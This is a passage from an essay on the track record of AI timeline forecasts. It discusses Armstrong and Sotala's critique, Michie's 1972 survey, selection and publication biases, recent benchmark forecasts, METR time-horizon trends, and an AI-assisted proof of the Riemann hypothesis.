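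In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala gave a general reason to expect such mistakes, which does not depend on their comparison of experts with non-experts, where there was a coding error. They drew on research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein into which tasks experts do well. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI will arrive only once, and a researcher who predicts it in 20 years may be close to retirement before finding out whether the prediction was right. Of the ten task features they listed, Armstrong and Sotala thought only one clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that people expect forecasts to contain some errors.

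They also pointed out that expert forecasts in their data often differed by fifty years. If people with the same training reach such different conclusions, their answers probably don't come from that training.

None of this depends on whether Darrach quoted Minsky accurately. But a lack of feedback explains only why forecasts are unreliable, not why they would be too early rather than too late. Anyone who cites the Minsky quote against short timelines is also claiming that experts tend to predict AI too early, and one quotation is very weak evidence for that.

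### What his contemporaries expected

Better evidence comes from the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Nature, 1973) how many years they thought it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Stuart Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf, lists how many people gave each answer.

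| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

These add up to 63, the figure that AI Impacts uses. The other four of the 67 people presumably skipped the question. Muehlhauser's percentages are shares of the 63, since 17 of 63 is 27% and 17 of 67 would be 25% (though 26 of 63 is closer to 41% than 42%).

Nobody chose five years, which is about the middle of the range in the Minsky quote, and only one person chose ten. Even the "15 years" that Darrach called a common remark would have been a minority view in this poll. The poll has weaknesses besides the apparent lack of options between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives little detail about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Opinion may also have shifted between 1970 and 1972.

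When Grace (2015) wrote *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. Since then, the 20 people who chose 50 years have also been proved wrong, because they were predicting 2022. In total, 37 of the 63 people polled (59%) were too optimistic. Still, most of the 63 were much less optimistic than the Minsky quote, and about two fifths did not predict too early a date, although some of those may have meant "never".

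Michie wrote that an objective basis for forecasting was "lacking at present" and offered the poll only as a sample of opinion. He also had a good explanation of why everyday tasks were hard to automate. The Apollo guidance computer could take a spacecraft to the Moon because its programmers had prepared for nearly every situation, but a robot on its way to the tobacconist's would have to cope with blocked stairs, locked doors and other people.

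Claude Shannon had been cautious ten years earlier. At the 1961 panel where Minsky speculated about the IBM 704, Shannon said a computer could imitate the brain only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that use rules of thumb to guide a search. But he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

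John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the committee on machine translation, told the same panel that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy said that Pierce's general picture of the field was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" when Minsky bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person.

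Muehlhauser guesses that with more than 40 hours of study at the time, he would have sided with Shannon and Pierce. With fewer than 15 hours, spent mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might have believed the hype. He wrote this knowing the outcome, and it is a mistake to pick experts by outcome, whether one picks Minsky for being wrong or Shannon and Pierce for being right. Muehlhauser found no other early AI scientist on record as a pessimist. Most early publications in the field don't mention dates, perhaps because doubters had less reason to write about dates.

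### Why failed forecasts tend to be short

The Minsky quote is famous partly because its prediction failed, so it is not representative of expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that the failed predictions in their data looked much like all the others, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts objected that forecasts of short timelines are the first to fail.

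A small example shows the problem. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict human-level AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. If no such machine has appeared by the start of 2011, the twelve forecasts stand like this:

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed | failed | failed |
| 1990 | failed | failed | open |
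| 2000 | failed | open | open |
| 2010 | open | open | open |

Of the six failed forecasts, three were for 10 years, two for 20 and one for 30, an average of just under 17 years. The average for all twelve forecasts is 20 years. The failed forecasts are shorter on average because some of the longer ones haven't had time to fail, not because the forecasters' habits changed.

If the full set does look like the failures, with forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 years in the ratio 3:2:1, then the newer forecasts must be shorter on average than the nine from 1980 to 2000, which contain three of each length. The newer ones could be, for instance, six forecasts of 10 years, three of 20 and none of 30. A close match between the failures and the whole set therefore suggests that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

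AI Impacts didn't think this showed that modern forecasts are reliable. It found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, which suggests that people may not be using what they learn as time passes. But it noted that reasonable beliefs can produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, will give a median forecast of about 23 years away, whether asked in 1970 or 2000.

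### Who makes their forecasts public?

People who expect AI soon are also more likely to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Books and articles need something surprising in them, and AI ten years away worries people more than AI a hundred years away. A book's subject can also exclude later predictions. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it.

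To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts made seven comparisons between surveys and public statements by similar groups. The survey median was later than the statements by 7, 11 and 23 years in three comparisons and earlier by 2 years in one. In the other three, it fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts put the difference at roughly a decade or a little less, but seven comparisons are too few for a precise estimate.

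The forecast in the Minsky quote is about 45 years shorter than the median answer in the 1972 poll, so publication bias of a typical size explains only a small part of the gap. If the quote is accurate, Minsky was an outlier. Darrach was also writing for a mass magazine and had a strong incentive to lead with the most dramatic forecast he heard.

Surveys have their own bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts thought that this could shorten experts' timelines by decades. This is a valid reason to doubt expert timelines, and it doesn't depend on the Minsky quote.

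### Recent forecasts

By 2016, Muehlhauser had encountered the argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because people have repeatedly exaggerated AI's prospects in the past. Gary Smith used the Minsky quote in a similar way in 2022. No prominent critic seems to have based an argument on the quote in 2025 or 2026, when people have argued more about recent forecasts and measured trends.

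Muehlhauser himself found only one early period of hype about human-level AI specifically, which weakens the case for saying "repeatedly". One episode of optimism in a small field is weak support for a general rule.

Recent forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, checks a selection of AI predictions every year, and most of those about 2025 overestimated progress. One forecaster expected a model to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was about 37%. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor marked "mostly false". Taylor warns that the sample leans towards optimists, because people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress. Taylor also underestimated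 progress in a prediction about how well language models would handle a word puzzle and similar tasks.

A survey avoids some of this, since everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
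| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

The median forecast was very close for research and mathematics, somewhat too high for software, and too low for computer use, cybersecurity and, above all, revenue. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which OpenAI did. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That made this group more likely than most to be too optimistic, but its revenue forecast was too low by almost half.

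Professional researchers have also had some success over longer periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey of 352 experts. On one set of milestones, they were wrong only once, when they were 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by now. The article's assessment of the 2022 follow-up survey is much less favorable.

Accurate forecasts of test scores don't show who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected it by 2030 forecast the scores about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter.

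### From a measured trend to a date

Forecasters now have something closer to the objective basis that Michie lacked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, although the 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks.

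Forecasts about a trend like this can be proved wrong within months. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years or so, with models reaching two-week tasks around the start of 2028. By November 2026 that looked too slow, since the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace, models would go from 27-hour tasks to two-week tasks (80 working hours) by about May 2027. Nobody could have checked the Minsky quote this way in 1971, because there was no agreed measure of how far Shakey was from an average human being. People could only wait for the deadline.

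However, this feedback is mostly about software. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration since 2024, but warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR has since found improvement on tasks that are hard to score as well, which makes that worry less serious. Greasing a car and playing office politics, two of the abilities in the Minsky quote, are still very different from anything in METR's tests.

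Turning the trend into a date also requires choosing what time horizon counts as human-level AI, and METR's measurements can't settle that. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, models will reach tasks of one working month in about September 2027, one working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028 and ten working years in autumn 2029. At Greenblatt's slower rate, ten working years would take until 2031. The choice of threshold and small changes in pace therefore move the date by years, even if software tasks are the right ones to measure.

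Some people make this inference openly. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* says the pace suggests a median of three years until human-level AI, but predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up more of the spending on computing. It hadn't slowed by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Others leave the inference unstated. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics can challenge the inference directly, and the 1970 forecast gives them little help because it rested on no such data.

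### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala thought people are much better at forecasting "grind" than "insight". They used "grind" to mean progress that comes from work and money, such as finishing a video game or improving computer chips. Their first example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and they took the age of this one as a hint that a solution probably wasn't close.

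Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

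This doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the date. Armstrong and Sotala wrote 14 years before the proof, so they were right to think it wasn't close. Taylor's list of failures includes one of the closest forecasts, Aidan McLau's 2024 estimate of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and another company's model helped prove it less than eleven months after the deadline. A simple count of failed predictions would treat this one the same as the Minsky quote, which missed by decades.

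The proof does make the line between grind and insight less clear. If models can supply insights, the time needed to solve a hard problem may depend more on how capable the models are and how much computing people use. That is closer to grind, and perhaps easier to forecast. AI can now help find new ideas, which also makes it harder to argue that human-level AI must be far away because it needs them.

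But Armstrong and Sotala had already noted that everyone knew exactly what the Riemann hypothesis was and lacked only the proof, whereas nobody knows which insights human-level AI requires. A computer can also check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check whether a machine has the general intelligence of an average person. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a harder test, in which an AI would have to come up with something like a new Riemann hypothesis instead of proving an existing one. He thought this was probably three to five years away.
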